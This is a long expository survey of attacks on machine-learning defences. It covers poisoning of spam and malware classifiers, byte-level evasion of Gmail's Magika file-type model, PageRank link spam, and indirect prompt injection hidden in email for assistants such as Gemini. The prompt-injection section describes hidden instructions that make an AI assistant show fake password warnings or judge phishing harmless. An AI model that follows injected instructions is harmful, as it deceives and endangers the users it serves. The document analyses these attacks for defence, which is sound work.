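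If complaints lead directly to a penalty, anyone with enough accounts can impose that penalty on someone else. Making a complaint takes almost no effort, while the target may lose customers or have its mail blocked. Requiring a minimum number of complaints does not prevent this, because an attacker can open more accounts. The minimum can also protect spammers. When a member of a network operators' mailing list suggested that Yahoo wait for at least two complaints about a source, Ramasubramanian (2009), in *Yahoo and their mail filters*, replied that "horizontally scaling" spammers would exploit the rule. Such spammers send from many addresses, which can keep complaints about each one below the minimum.

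Bursztein recommends checking whether complaints are genuine and combining them with other evidence before penalising anyone. He also warns against assuming that whoever benefits from abuse is responsible for it. Attackers have bought fake likes for other people's content, either to hide their own activity or to get innocent users punished.

### Countermeasures against a patient attacker

To protect the training data, Bursztein recommends limiting each reporter's influence, comparing each new model with the old one, and testing it on a golden dataset. He gives no figures for how well this worked at Google. A spammer with many accounts and plenty of time would be a hard test for these measures.

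A service can limit influence by capping the number of examples it accepts from each user or IP address, or by giving less weight to each further report. Suppose an account's first report has a weight of 1, its second 1/2, its third 1/3, and so on. An account that files 100 reports then has a total weight of about 5, but 100 accounts that file one report each have a combined weight of 100. An attacker can therefore avoid the reduction by spreading reports over many accounts. If the 1.1 million suspect accounts in the webmail study had voted once each, neither a cap nor decaying weights would have reduced their total.

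The service therefore also has to find accounts that act together. Ramachandran and colleagues did this by clustering accounts, with a false-positive rate of 0.17%. Their method found nearly ten times as many compromised accounts as earlier clustering methods, which looked for accounts that sent spam.

Another approach gives each user a personal filter on top of the shared one. Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues (2009), in *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick*, trained both together so that the personal part could absorb one user's unusual labels. They then gave random labels to the mail of 20% or 40% of users. With enough memory, the combined filter clearly beat a single shared one. The researchers considered random labels harder to handle than consistently false ones, which a personal filter could learn to reverse. But they did not test thousands of accounts that all vote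 for the same spam campaign, and the shared filter might treat those votes as the general opinion.

Comparing models on the same traffic can reveal a sudden change. In a "dark launch", the new model processes live mail, but only the old model's verdicts take effect. If the new model accepts thousands of messages that the old one blocks, engineers can investigate before releasing it. An attacker can avoid setting off an alarm by keeping each change small. If the alarm goes off when 1% of verdicts change, shifting 0.5% a week in the same direction could change 10% in 20 weeks.

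Nelson describes a gradual attack of this kind on a detector that looked for unusual network traffic and was retrained every week. The attacker added decoy traffic and increased the amount by 1% to 15% a week. Faster increases made the detector miss many more attacks within a few weeks, while slower ones took many weeks to have the same effect but were harder to notice. Also comparing each new model with a much older one would make slow changes easier to see, but ordinary changes in the mail would add up over that time too.

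A golden dataset is a fixed, checked set of examples that a new model must classify correctly before release. It should include both known attacks and normal content. Because the examples stay the same, an attacker can't escape the test just by poisoning the filter slowly. A dictionary attack would probably fail it at once, since it damages so much ordinary mail. A focused attack could pass because the test is unlikely to contain anything similar to the target message, which is also why focused attacks usually got past RONI. The dataset also needs new examples as mail changes. The service has to check their labels independently, because an attacker could poison the test through labels taken from user reports.

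### Poisoning experiments in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments have extended these attacks to other systems that keep learning after release. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied language models that learn from users' upvotes and downvotes. The attacker got a model to choose at random between a true and a false statement, then upvoted the response when the model chose the false one. A few hundred such interactions were enough to make the model repeat the falsehood in other conversations.

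In one version of the test, where the attacker could edit the training data directly, the model chose the planted falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, falling from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a broad test before release could easily miss that kind of damage. However, the poisoned examples made up 10% of a training set of only 2,000, a far larger share than one user of a popular service would normally supply.

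In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) poisoned 1% of the training data of a safety classifier that learns from newly discovered attacks on chatbots. This made the classifier block up to 100% of harmless requests of a kind they chose.

Malware detectors that learn from a constant supply of new files face a similar risk. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026) tested a detector whose training data included altered malware labelled "harmless". Lightly altered files did the most damage. When they made up 2.85% of the incoming data, the detector caught only 86% of malware. Its performance remained stable when the altered files were labelled correctly, whereas even correctly labelled spam could corrupt SpamBayes. A screening step removed 95.6% of the most heavily altered files, which had done less damage, but it also discarded 15.5% of the clean data.

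An outsider may be able to cause such labelling errors, because developers of malware detectors often take their labels from antivirus software. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes an attack that uses files the antivirus software misjudges, so they enter the training data with the wrong label. When the labels came from a single antivirus product, the attack could make a detector accept chosen malware or flag chosen harmless files as malicious.

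## Misrouting malware in Gmail's attachment scanner

Malware can get past a mail service without fooling any malware detector if another component sends the file to the wrong detector. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (October 2025), Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind altered a malicious PDF so that Gmail no longer identified it as a PDF, and Gmail delivered it. The model they fooled, Magika, identifies file types but does not judge whether a file is dangerous.

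### Why Gmail identifies files before scanning them

The most thorough malware scanners are slow and specialised. One might examine PDFs and another JavaScript, and running all of them on every attachment would take too much computation. Gmail therefore starts with a fast scanner that checks the attachment for signatures, which are patterns from known malware. If this scanner finds none, one or more identifiers determine the file's type, and the system sends the file to a scanner for that type. A malicious PDF that goes to the scanner for Windows programs may pass because that scanner does not check for PDF malware.

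Identifying a file's type is hard because anyone can rename a file and its bytes carry no label that software can trust. The standard Unix tool, "file", relies on handwritten rules. *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a line of JavaScript that this tool recognised only without the spaces around its equals sign.

Magika replaces the rules with a neural network. It reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file. Because it ignores the rest, it takes about as long to identify a large file as a small one. The network calculates a probability for each of 113 file types. Magika reports the most likely type if its probability exceeds a threshold for that type, and otherwise reports only generic text or unknown data.

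Magika had an average F1 score of 99% on 1.2 million test files. This score combines the share of files of each type that a tool identifies with the share of its identifications that are correct. The best older tool scored 88%, even counting only the file types it supported.

Google's *Magika* (2024), the announcement of the model's public release, reports that the company used the model on hundreds of billions of files a week. The model allowed Google to scan 11% more files with its specialised detectors of malicious documents. Fratantonio and colleagues estimate that each day it sends Microsoft Office malware scanners several million files that earlier methods would not have sent them. Magika therefore probably helped Gmail catch more ordinary malware, although it also gave attackers something new to exploit.

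The 99% score does not measure how well Magika resists deception. Many of the training and test files came from VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products. Fratantonio's team left out every VirusTotal file that any product flagged, because malware is more likely to disguise its type. This made the labels more reliable, but Magika therefore learned mostly from files that nobody had designed to mislead it. The team warned that attackers might fool Magika with small changes to a file, since anyone could download the model.

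### Finding the bytes to change

Nasr and colleagues suspected that Gmail used the parameters Google had published. They sent several files through Gmail, and the results matched those of the public version. They could therefore plan a white-box attack on a live service, doing all the trial and error on their own computers.

The attack adapts a search method that other researchers developed to find text that manipulates a language model when added to a prompt. A byte is a whole number from 0 to 255, so the program cannot follow the gradient in tiny steps. Instead, at each step it uses the gradient to estimate which bytes are likely to affect Magika's output most, makes many copies of the file with one of those bytes changed in each, and runs the copies through Magika. It keeps the copy that moves the output furthest from the correct type and repeats the process from there. Testing more copies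 per step improved the results up to about 8,000 copies, after which the gains were small.

In the first experiment, the program could change any byte, even if this broke the file. The researchers used 1,130 files, ten of each type. Changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of them. Although five bytes are a tiny part of a file several megabytes long, they are about 0.3% of what Magika reads. Nasr and colleagues note that attacks on other models typically make changes of this relative size.

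The files came from Magika's own test set, which excluded the flagged VirusTotal files. The result therefore measures how easily Magika misclassifies files, but not how often altered malware would still run.

### Keeping the file usable

A malicious file is no use to the attacker if the victim can't open it. A PDF normally needs the marker that identifies it as a PDF, and many formats store lengths, positions or checksums that must match the contents. In a second experiment, Nasr and colleagues changed only "blind spots", which are bytes that can take any value without affecting how the file works.

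Most file formats have plenty of places to put arbitrary bytes. ZIP archives can start some way into a file, so an attacker can fill the beginning with anything. Most document, image and program formats allow comments or descriptive data. Albertini (2024), in *LibMagic, Yara, TrID, Magika… An overview of file type identifiers*, describes a tool that automatically inserts a kilobyte of free space into a file. Albertini works at Google and was one of Nasr's co-authors.

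Software can also accept files that a format's official specification does not allow. Lagadec (2025) reports in *How to better identify (weaponized) file formats* that almost all PDF viewers accept up to a kilobyte of unrelated data before the PDF begins. That is twice as much as Magika read from the start of a file. Lagadec traces this tolerance to the 1990s, when web browsers could not open PDFs and people put a small web page at the front of the file to explain how to get a viewer.

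Nasr's team tested seven formats:

| Format | Where the researchers changed bytes |
|---|---|
| PDF and JavaScript | Comments in the code |
| ZIP | Names of the files in the archive |
| Word and Excel | Comments and names |
| ELF (Linux programs) | Extra jump instructions |
| PNG images | Text sections |

With 13 changed bytes, the attack succeeded 90% of the time on all seven formats. It always succeeded with enough changes, and Word and Excel files required the most changes.

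The number of bytes changed is a poor measure of the attacker's effort. When a program chooses the changes, altering 100 bytes of a comment is hardly more work than altering ten, and a person reading the file sees neither change. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this, and use the count mainly to show how vulnerable a model is and to compare defences.

### Getting a malicious PDF through Gmail

The researchers then tried the attack on Gmail itself, with the Gmail team's permission. They chose a malicious PDF from VirusTotal that popular antivirus products did not detect, so it would get past the signature check. They altered it to fool both Magika and older file-type tools.

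The researchers also had to remove the ".pdf" extension from the altered PDF's name, because Gmail appeared to send any file with that extension to the PDF scanner, whatever type Magika assigned it. Gmail also rejected a file named "sample.exe". Without the extension, the altered PDF arrived in a second account that the researchers controlled.

The 90% success rate comes from tests on Magika alone. The paper's abstract mentions it in the same sentence as the delivery through Gmail, which could give the impression that 90% of altered malware got through. The Gmail test is a demonstration with one PDF, and the paper gives no success rate for the whole system. It also gives no result for the same PDF with its extension removed but its bytes unaltered, which would help to show how much of the success was due to fooling Magika.

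### Whether the attack would work on a real victim

Two of the conditions are easy for a criminal to meet. New malware has no known signature, and an attacker can check a file against antivirus products before sending it. Permission from Gmail protected other users but was not technically required.

The missing extension is a bigger obstacle. Lagadec points out that Windows, macOS and Linux all use the extension to decide which program opens a file. On many computers, double-clicking a PDF without one would not open a PDF viewer. Nasr and colleagues made a file that still opened correctly on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, because Linux desktops can also recognise a file by its contents. Other victims would have to add the extension themselves. The researchers suggest that an attacker could persuade them to, but acknowledge that some people would be less likely to open such a file. As it stood,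 the attack was a poor way to infect large numbers of Windows users, though it might have worked against a specific target who used Linux or followed the attacker's instructions.

However, real attackers have found ways to confuse file-type tools while keeping a useful extension. Some use polyglots, files that are valid in more than one format. In 2020, attackers added a malicious Java program to a legitimate Windows installer. The "file" tool identified the result as an installer, but it ran as a Java program because its name ended in ".jar". Magika's output varied between installer and Java program.

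Koch, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Where the Polyglots Are*, searched public reports of attacks and found 30 polyglot files and 15 attacks that used them. In one of these attacks, a group linked to North Korea hid malicious code in an image. Koch and colleagues also cite an earlier test in which four commercial malware detectors missed all 199 files that combined a picture with a malicious Java program, probably because the detectors treated the files as pictures. These cases show that criminals exploit errors in file identification, but not that they have got past Gmail this way.

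### Fooling Magika without gradients

Outsiders have also fooled Magika with much simpler methods. In July 2024, lebr0nli reported in *TGA file footer can be used to create adversarial examples* that adding the ending of a TGA image to a Linux program made Magika identify the program as an image, with the maximum score of 1.0. The program still ran. The maintainers replied that a newer version of the model identified the file correctly, but that making Magika completely resistant was "likely an impossible task".

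Lagadec added a few kilobytes of blank space before and after more than 1,000 malicious PowerShell and JavaScript files. Magika identified every one as plain text. The version that Lagadec describes reads only the first and last 1,024 bytes of a file, so the padding can push the script outside the bytes it reads. According to the 2024 paper on Magika, the tool strips blank space from both ends before selecting the bytes. Lagadec's result suggests that the newer version strips only a limited amount, if any.

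Magika misidentified one malicious PDF in a public malware collection as a security certificate before any researcher altered the file. The PDF had a few random bytes before its PDF marker, and the "file" tool classified it as unknown data. Placing data before the marker requires no gradient calculation, and Lagadec says it is still an effective way to get past many PDF filters.

These tests used the public software, and other checks in Gmail might have caught the files. The results still weaken the argument by Nasr and colleagues that an attacker targeting Magika should prefer gradient-based methods to simpler changes. The gradient search works on many formats, but an attacker who needs only one may find an easier way.

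### Defences that a determined attacker could copy

To protect Gmail, Nasr and colleagues looked for a way to make the private model differ from the public one. They assumed the attacker knew how Google trained the private model and could collect similar data and train substitutes, but did not have the private parameters or other secrets.

The simplest defense was to retrain Magika from a different random starting point and keep the new parameters private. Attacks built on a single substitute model then succeeded only 35% of the time with ten changed bytes. But an attacker can train several substitutes and look for changes that fool all of them, since these are more likely to exploit something the models have in common. With enough substitutes, the attack became almost as effective as a direct attack on the private model. Changing the private model's architecture also helped at first, but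 attackers could improve their results by training substitutes with various architectures.

Another option was to hide which bytes the private model reads. The researchers moved each of the three sections by up to a few hundred bytes and varied their lengths, keeping the total at 1,536 bytes. This made it much harder to transfer an attack from a single substitute model. An attacker who trained up to 4,096 models with different random settings could still succeed more than 90% of the time. Sending the target test files to narrow down the settings reduced the computing needed.

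The researchers also tried adversarial training, which adds altered files with their correct labels to the training data. The private model then resisted about as many changed bytes as the altered training files contained, but attacks that changed more bytes still worked. The training also lowered accuracy on unaltered files, from 99% to 97% when it included changes of up to ten bytes, and to below 90% with changes of up to 15. At Gmail's scale, even the smaller drop would affect a huge number of attachments. An attacker could also train substitute models in the same way.

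The last of these defences, similarity unpairing, changes the public model so that its gradients are a poor guide to the private one. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, developed it for companies that release a small version of a model they run on their servers. The public model continues training for a short time to minimise

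*L* = *L*<sub>error</sub> + *λC*

*L*<sub>error</sub> measures the public model's mistakes on file types, *C* measures how similar its gradients are to the private model's, and *λ* sets how much the similarity counts. If *λ* were zero, this would be ordinary training. A larger value pushes the public model harder to react to changed bytes differently from the private one, while still giving correct answers.

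Hong and colleagues had found that unpairing made attacks on image classifiers transfer 50–80% less often. Unpairing also reduced transfer for Magika, with little effect on the public model's accuracy. But attackers who knew about the method could make more unpaired models themselves and attack them together, which again greatly reduced the number of bytes they needed to change.

### The defence that Gmail adopted

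An attacker can imitate a retrained model or guess which bytes it reads, because the sensible choices are limited. Nasr and colleagues therefore added a secret key, which is much harder to guess. Before the private model processes a file, the system scrambles the 1,536 bytes with this key, using part of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES).

AES encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes, so there are 96 blocks. A standard AES round replaces each byte using a fixed table, rearranges the bytes within the block, mixes them in groups of four and combines the result with part of the key. Changing one input byte therefore changes four output bytes. Full AES has at least ten rounds, but Gmail's defence uses one.

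The private model learns from scrambled files without unscrambling them. It can still find patterns because the same 16 bytes always produce the same output under the same key. More rounds of encryption hide more of the structure the model needs, and its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers added them. Accuracy also fell when they used a mode of AES that makes each block depend on the one before.

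To test the defence, the researchers simulated an attacker with substantial computing power. They trained 512 substitute models with different keys and searched for changes that fooled all of them. Even with 50 changed bytes, only 20% of the attacks worked on the private model. Some of those successes may not have been due to transfer, since changing many bytes at random also causes errors.

According to the paper, the defence tests used the same 1,130 files as the first experiment, so the 20% is best compared with the five-byte result, not the 13-byte one. The test might have been even harder for the attacker if the files had been required to keep working.

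One round of scrambling adds less than a microsecond to the roughly six milliseconds Magika takes per file. Google has deployed the defence in Gmail, and Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks no longer work there.

The defence doesn't help if an attacker obtains the private parameters and the key. An attacker could also try to learn from Gmail's responses to a very large number of test files, or find changes that transfer from an unrelated model. The researchers claim only that access to the public model no longer gives an attacker an advantage.

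Scrambling with a secret key also doesn't help if blank space pushes a script outside the part of the file that the model reads. The version of Magika in Gmail differs from the one Lagadec tested, so it is unclear whether his method would work there.

### What publishing the model cost and gained

The main problem was that attackers could prepare an attack on Gmail in private, without sending it thousands of test files and risking having their accounts blocked. Hong and colleagues measured this kind of advantage for 19 pairs of image classifiers and found that an attacker who had the small public version of a model needed 10 to 100 times fewer queries to fool the private one. Google's position was worse because its public and private models were identical.

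Keeping the parameters secret would have made the attack more expensive, but not impossible. Magika's training files came from GitHub and VirusTotal, and Nasr's team collected 20 million similar files to train their substitute models. Training the original model took almost seven days on one high-end consumer graphics card. At that rate, training 512 substitutes on a single card would take nearly ten years. A well-funded group could rent many cards, but most spammers would probably look for an easier method.

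Google published Magika so that other software could identify files more accurately and researchers could use it on large collections. *Announcing Magika 1.0* (Google, 2025) reports more than a million downloads a month. VirusTotal and abuse.ch, which also collects malware, use it. Publication also made it easier for outsiders to find faults, as lebr0nli did, and for Nasr's team to develop the attack. The team included people who had built Magika, so Google could have run a similar study on a secret model, but outsiders could not have checked that model.

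The fix lets Google keep most of these benefits, because it can still publish the software, a working model and the defence's code as long as Gmail uses different parameters and a secret key. The researchers did not publish their attack code to avoid helping criminals, but offered universities access to it.

### A file-type tool in a security role

Magika wasn't designed to withstand attacks, and its developers said so. A mistake is a minor nuisance when Magika is used to choose the colours in which a code editor displays a program, but in Gmail it could keep a malicious file from the scanner most likely to detect it. Gmail added Magika alongside its older file-type tools because it was more accurate on many important types, and for those types Gmail came to rely on Magika's resistance to attack as well.

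Defenders can make Magika harder to fool or limit the effect of its mistakes. Gmail already did the latter for files with a ".pdf" extension, which apparently went to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's classification. The researchers therefore had to remove the extension, which made their attack less practical.

Lagadec proposes extending this idea. His experimental tool first checks whether a file's contents match its extension, which usually determines what happens when the victim opens the file. If the extension is missing or unknown, or the check fails, the tool relies on the contents alone. Nasr's PDF had no extension, so the tool would still have had to identify it by its contents. Albertini suggests wiping the first few bytes of a suspicious file and identifying it again, which could expose a misleading beginning.

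Koch and colleagues recommend sending a polyglot to a scanner for each of its formats, or quarantining it. The extra scans take more computing time, so the system first has to decide which files need them. The neural network they trained to do this had an F1 score of 99.2% on a collection that included polyglots modelled on real attacks, compared with 93.3% for the best existing tool. Attackers would have a reason to fool this network too, because it would decide which files get the extra scans.

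## Hidden instructions in email that AI models read

Many mail programs now include a language model that summarises messages, answers questions about the mailbox and drafts replies. Text hidden from the reader can make the model write something the attacker chose, whereas the spammer who hid reputable domain names in a Gmail message could hope only for a better spam score.

### How a message becomes an instruction

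When a user asks for a summary of an email, the mail program builds a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the email itself. The language model receives the prompt as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark where the email begins and ends and train the model to follow only the instructions outside those marks, but nothing in the model's design enforces this. A sentence in the email that looks like a request can therefore have the same effect as a request from the user.

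Prompt injection means placing text or sound in material that a language model processes, so that the model treats it as an instruction. The injection is indirect when the attacker puts it in something that another person asks the model to process, such as an email or shared document.

Databases have a similar weakness, which attackers exploit by typing commands into forms that expect a name or an address. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately. They can't do the same with a language model, because it receives both requests and data as text.

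Senders can use formatting to hide the instruction from people. Most commercial email uses HTML, the code behind web pages, which lets the sender choose the size and colour of the text. If the text is white on a white background or has a font size of zero, the reader sees only blank space, but a model that receives the HTML still gets every word. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) lists other hiding places that the security company Barracuda often sees, including comments in the code, characters with no width, and Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits.

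An attacker doesn't always need to hide the instructions. Mitch Ashley, an industry analyst quoted in Security Boulevard's *Google Gemini AI Flaw Could Lead to Gmail Compromise, Phishing* (2025), points out that an attacker could also put them in the disclaimer at the bottom of an email.

### A false security warning in Gmail

In 2024, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer used white text to hide instructions for Gemini, Google's AI model (Martin and Yeung, 2024, *New Gemini for Workspace Vulnerability Enabling Phishing & Content Manipulation*). They sent themselves an email and asked the Gemini sidebar in Gmail about it. Gemini replied that their password had been compromised and gave them a lookalike web address for changing it. In Google Drive, an instruction in one document changed Gemini's summary of another, and this also worked with a document shared from a second account.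 Google closed the report on the Gmail attack as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)".

A similar attack received much more attention the following summer. Figueroa published it on 10 July in *Phishing For Gemini* (2025) for 0DIN, a programme Mozilla founded to pay researchers who find flaws in generative AI. Figueroa manages the programme but did not discover the flaw. 0DIN's *Google Gemini G-Suite Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) credits "blurrylogic" and gives the disclosure date as 4 February, five months before publication.

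The attacker writes an ordinary email and adds an invisible instruction for Gemini to end its response with a warning that the user's Gmail password has been compromised, along with a phone number to call. Tags around the instruction make it look like an administrator's command. The email needs no link or attachment, two things that filters commonly check. When the recipient clicks "Summarize this email", the warning appears below the summary. A recipient who calls the number reaches the attacker, who can then ask for the password.

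The warning is persuasive because it appears in Google's interface, where users expect the text to come from Google. Figueroa believes the administrator tags helped by making Gemini give the instruction higher priority. That is plausible, but he reports no comparison with an untagged version and no success rate. 0DIN rated the risk moderate because an attacker could send the email in bulk but would still need each victim to act.

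A reporter for Information Age repeated the attack, in a story republished by Startup Daily, and got Gemini to include a link to an active phishing site. The reporter found that hidden prompts also worked in the summaries Gmail generates for longer threads without the victim asking for them.

Google told reporters that it had seen no evidence of attackers using the method. Johnivan (2025), in *Hackers Can Hide Malicious Code in Gemini’s Email Summaries*, adds that neither 0DIN nor the anonymous finder knew of any verified case. In July 2025, the method was therefore known only from a demonstration on a live product, which was easy to repeat.

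### The phishing email of August 2025

A month later, an analyst called Anurag described a phishing email that seemed to contain a prompt for AI tools. The visible part was a conventional warning that the recipient's password was about to expire. Its link led through a Microsoft address and a CAPTCHA that kept out automated scanners to a fake Gmail login page.

The unusual text was in the email's plain-text part, which is meant for programs that don't display HTML and which most recipients never see. *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2025) reports that the text contained instructions for very long, many-layered reasoning from numerous perspectives. It did not advertise anything or help to deceive the recipient.

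Anurag inferred that the attackers wanted to distract the AI tools that security teams use to sort suspicious mail. Pointless reasoning might make a model take too long or miss the malicious link. Anurag added that this was not certain and that the text could also be "obfuscation noise or even a false flag". Cyber Security News' *New Gmail Phishing Attack Uses AI Prompt Injection to Evade Detection* presents the purpose as known. Neither article describes a test in which the text distracted an AI tool.

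The email reached an inbox, but this does not show that the hidden text fooled Gmail's filter. Cyber Security News reports that the email passed two sender checks, SPF and DKIM, and failed a third, DMARC. SPF checks whether a server has permission to send mail for a domain, and DKIM checks a domain's digital signature. DMARC requires at least one of those domains to match the sender address shown to the recipient. According to the article, this combination let the email through, but a DMARC failure normally counts against a message. The attackers had sent the email through SendGrid, a legitimate bulk-mail service, and its first link led to a genuine Microsoft domain. Either might explain the delivery, even if no language model processed the hidden text.

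The coverage seems to go back to one blog post. OffSeq's *New Gmail Phishing Scam Uses AI-Style Prompt Injection to Evade Detection*, an entry in a threat database, traces the report to a malwr-analysis.com post dated 24 August 2025. OffSeq found the post through a Reddit link and added an AI-generated analysis, which rates the threat as medium and mentions no known exploits in the wild, even though the post described an actual phishing email. The articles and the database entry should therefore not count as independent confirmation of what the attackers intended.

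### Clearer cases in 2026

Later finds are stronger evidence that criminals are trying prompt injection. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, report that almost all the injections their company, Sublime Security, sees in real email try to make an AI security tool judge the message harmless. This is a form of evasion, like adding words common in legitimate mail to spam, but the attacker asks the AI tool for a harmless verdict instead of shifting a filter's score.

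The example that Scholten and Filar analyse in detail is harder to interpret. The attackers put small grey text below a fake invitation to review a document and a long blank space. The text imitated information about the user's browser tabs, and part of it was in the first person, as if an AI assistant were describing its own rules. Scholten and Filar think it was meant to make a scanner overlook the phishing link, and suggest that it might also have served as a tracking marker. It could also be left over from an AI assistant that the attackers used to write the email. Sublime's system caught the message and treated the hidden text as one of the signs of an attack, so an injection can make an email easier to detect, at least for a filter that checks for injections.

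Barracuda's findings of October 2026 are closer to the Gemini case. Mascellino describes an email that looked like internal correspondence and had a password-protected attachment, which many scanners cannot open. Hidden text was meant to make the recipient's AI assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant's summary might still persuade them to open it. Barracuda did not disclose how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino does not report that any assistant followed the instruction.

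### Google's layers of defence

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy*, published on 13 June 2025, four weeks before Figueroa's article, describes the company's protections for Gemini. They are an example of defence in depth, which means using several different protections in sequence so that if one fails to stop an attack, another still can. The last column of the table lists what each layer could do about a false warning that contains only a phone number.

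| Layer | How it works | Effect on the false warning |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | Gemini learns from examples of attacks to ignore instructions in data | Could prevent it |
| Content classifiers | Separate models look for malicious instructions, and the system removes the unsafe content or blocks the response | Could prevent it |
| Reminders | Extra instructions around the content tell Gemini to keep to the user's task | Could prevent it |
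| Link and image handling | The system removes suspicious links and does not load external images | None, as there is no link or image |
| User confirmation | Gemini asks before certain actions, such as deleting a calendar event | None, as a summary is not such an action |
| Notices | The user learns that a defence has blocked something | Helps only if another layer has worked |

Every layer that could prevent the false warning depends on a model responding correctly to the hidden text. In June 2025 Google was still rolling out the classifiers, and Johnivan wrote in mid-July that some safeguards were not fully in place, which may be why the attack still worked. Google also said that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but that figure does not measure protection against prompt injection.

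The rule against loading external images prevents a different harm, the theft of private text from the mailbox. An injected instruction can make an assistant include a picture in its answer and put private text into the picture's web address. When the mail program loads the picture, it sends that address, including the private text, to the attacker's server. If the program never loads external images, it doesn't send the address, even when the model has followed the injected instruction.

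Figueroa recommends removing invisible text before the model receives it, which would have stopped the email he described. Such a rule is hard to write because hidden text can be almost white, match a dark background, or sit outside the visible area. He also suggests quarantining emails that contain hidden text, but many legitimate newsletters hide a line of preview text in the same way, so a strict rule would quarantine those too. He also proposes checking the finished summary for phone numbers, links and urgent security language. This works however the attacker hid the instruction, though it would sometimes flag a summary of a genuine warning.

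### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A defence that does well against a fixed collection of attacks may do much worse against an adaptive attacker, who knows or guesses how it works and keeps changing the injection until one gets through. If a defence stops 98% of injections and an attacker tries 100 wordings, each with an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%. Real attempts are not independent, since a defence that blocks one wording will probably block similar ones, but an attacker can also learn from each failure, as Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer did when probing for good words.

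Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that prompt injection is not a technical problem that can be solved once and then set aside. Google collects new attacks from its own testers, outside researchers, public reports and software that repeatedly generates and refines attacks. It then creates variations of these attacks, using some to train its defences and others to test them.

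Retraining a model takes time, so Google also has rules that engineers can change quickly. A central "policy engine" controls how Gemini handles links and which tools it can use, alone or together. For an urgent threat, engineers can block a particular pattern of text while the classifiers are being updated. An attacker can probably get around such a block by rewording the injection, but it protects users from exact copies.

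Google measures a defence by simulating attacks on Gmail, Docs and other products with the defence switched on and then off. Gavish reports that training has made Gemini significantly better at ignoring injected instructions, but gives no success rates, so outsiders cannot tell how often attacks still work. The test attacks are variations on known ones, so even a published rate would be of little use in predicting how well the defences would work against a completely new technique.

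*Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* (Boero, 2026) reports that five experts from outside Google, interviewed at a French cybersecurity conference in late 2026, thought even the best models could not yet fend off hidden instructions. This is expert opinion rather than a measurement. It agrees with Barracuda's view that no single control would stop every variation.

### Assistants that can act

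The false warning in Gmail helped an attacker only if the victim made a phone call. Some consumer agents released in 2026 can send email and buy things, so an attack on them doesn't need the victim to act. An attacker could use hidden text to tell such an assistant to find a password-reset code in the mailbox and forward it, to order something, or to save a false "memory" that affects later conversations. Figueroa also mentions research on prompts that copy themselves. An email containing such a prompt would instruct the assistant to send the same text to the user's contacts, whose assistants might then do the same.

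Prompt injection works through Android notifications as well as email. *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports such an attack on Gemini. An assistant that handles notifications takes in text from anyone who can send the user a message.

Limiting what the assistant may do is more dependable than trying to recognise every injection. In *Claude can help manage your email inbox*, Egbon (2026) warns users not to let Anthropic's Claude send email without their approval. A company can also restrict combinations of tools. Gavish does not list Google's rules, but one might stop an assistant from emailing a new address after it has processed a stranger's message. Such a rule holds even if the model tries to follow the attacker's instruction, although it would also block some legitimate requests.

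Asking the user to confirm an action offers less protection if the user relies on the same assistant to explain it. In one of Barracuda's examples, an invoice email contained hidden instructions for the AI to add a false priority task about changing a supplier's payment details. Barracuda recommends human approval for such changes, but an employee who has read only the summary may approve the attacker's change. Approval is a better safeguard if the mail program shows the original message and the new account number, and if the employee calls the supplier on a number the company already had.

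## Raising a page in search results with artificial links

A spammer can raise a web page in search results without changing it, by creating other pages that link to it. This works because search engines treat links as evidence that a page is important. Writing for Google, Mayer (2005) explained in *Googlebombing 'failure'* that the company's programs ranked pages largely by the number and relative popularity of the sites that linked to them.

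### How PageRank turns links into a score

PageRank, the best-known method of scoring pages by their links, gives every page on the web a number. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, write it as

*p* = *cT*′*p* + (1 − *c*)/*N*

*N* is the number of pages and *p* is the list of their scores. *T* is a table of links. If page *i* links to page *j*, the entry for that pair is 1 divided by the number of links on page *i*, and otherwise it is zero. The dash after *T* means that rows and columns change places, so that each page collects score from the pages that link to it. The damping factor *c* is usually 0.85. For a single page, the equation means:

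score = *c* × (sum, over all pages that link to it, of their score / their number of links) + (1 − *c*)/*N*

A link therefore works like a vote. It counts for more if it comes from a page with a high score, and a page with many links splits its vote among them. Every page also gets a minimum score of (1 − *c*)/*N*, or 0.15/*N*, even if nobody links to it. This minimum makes votes easy to fake, because even a worthless page created by a spammer gets 0.15/*N* and can pass most of it on through its links.

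PageRank applies a fixed formula to the link graph and is not trained on labelled examples of good and bad pages. It belongs in this history because outsiders supply its input, some of them profit from a wrong result, and search engines later trained models to find the spam aimed at link-based ranking. The formula is also public, so spammers could work out in advance how much a set of links would raise a page's score.

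Search engines combine PageRank with other scores, including how well a page's text matches the search, so a high PageRank alone is not enough to reach the top of the results.

### What a spam farm gains

A spam farm is a group of pages that a spammer controls and uses to raise one target page. In the farm that Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina analysed, *k* boosting pages link only to the target, and the target links back to all of them. The target may also have links from outside the farm. If *L* is the PageRank that arrives through those links, *t* the target's score and *b* the score of each boosting page, then

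*b* = *ct*/*k* + (1 − *c*)/*N*

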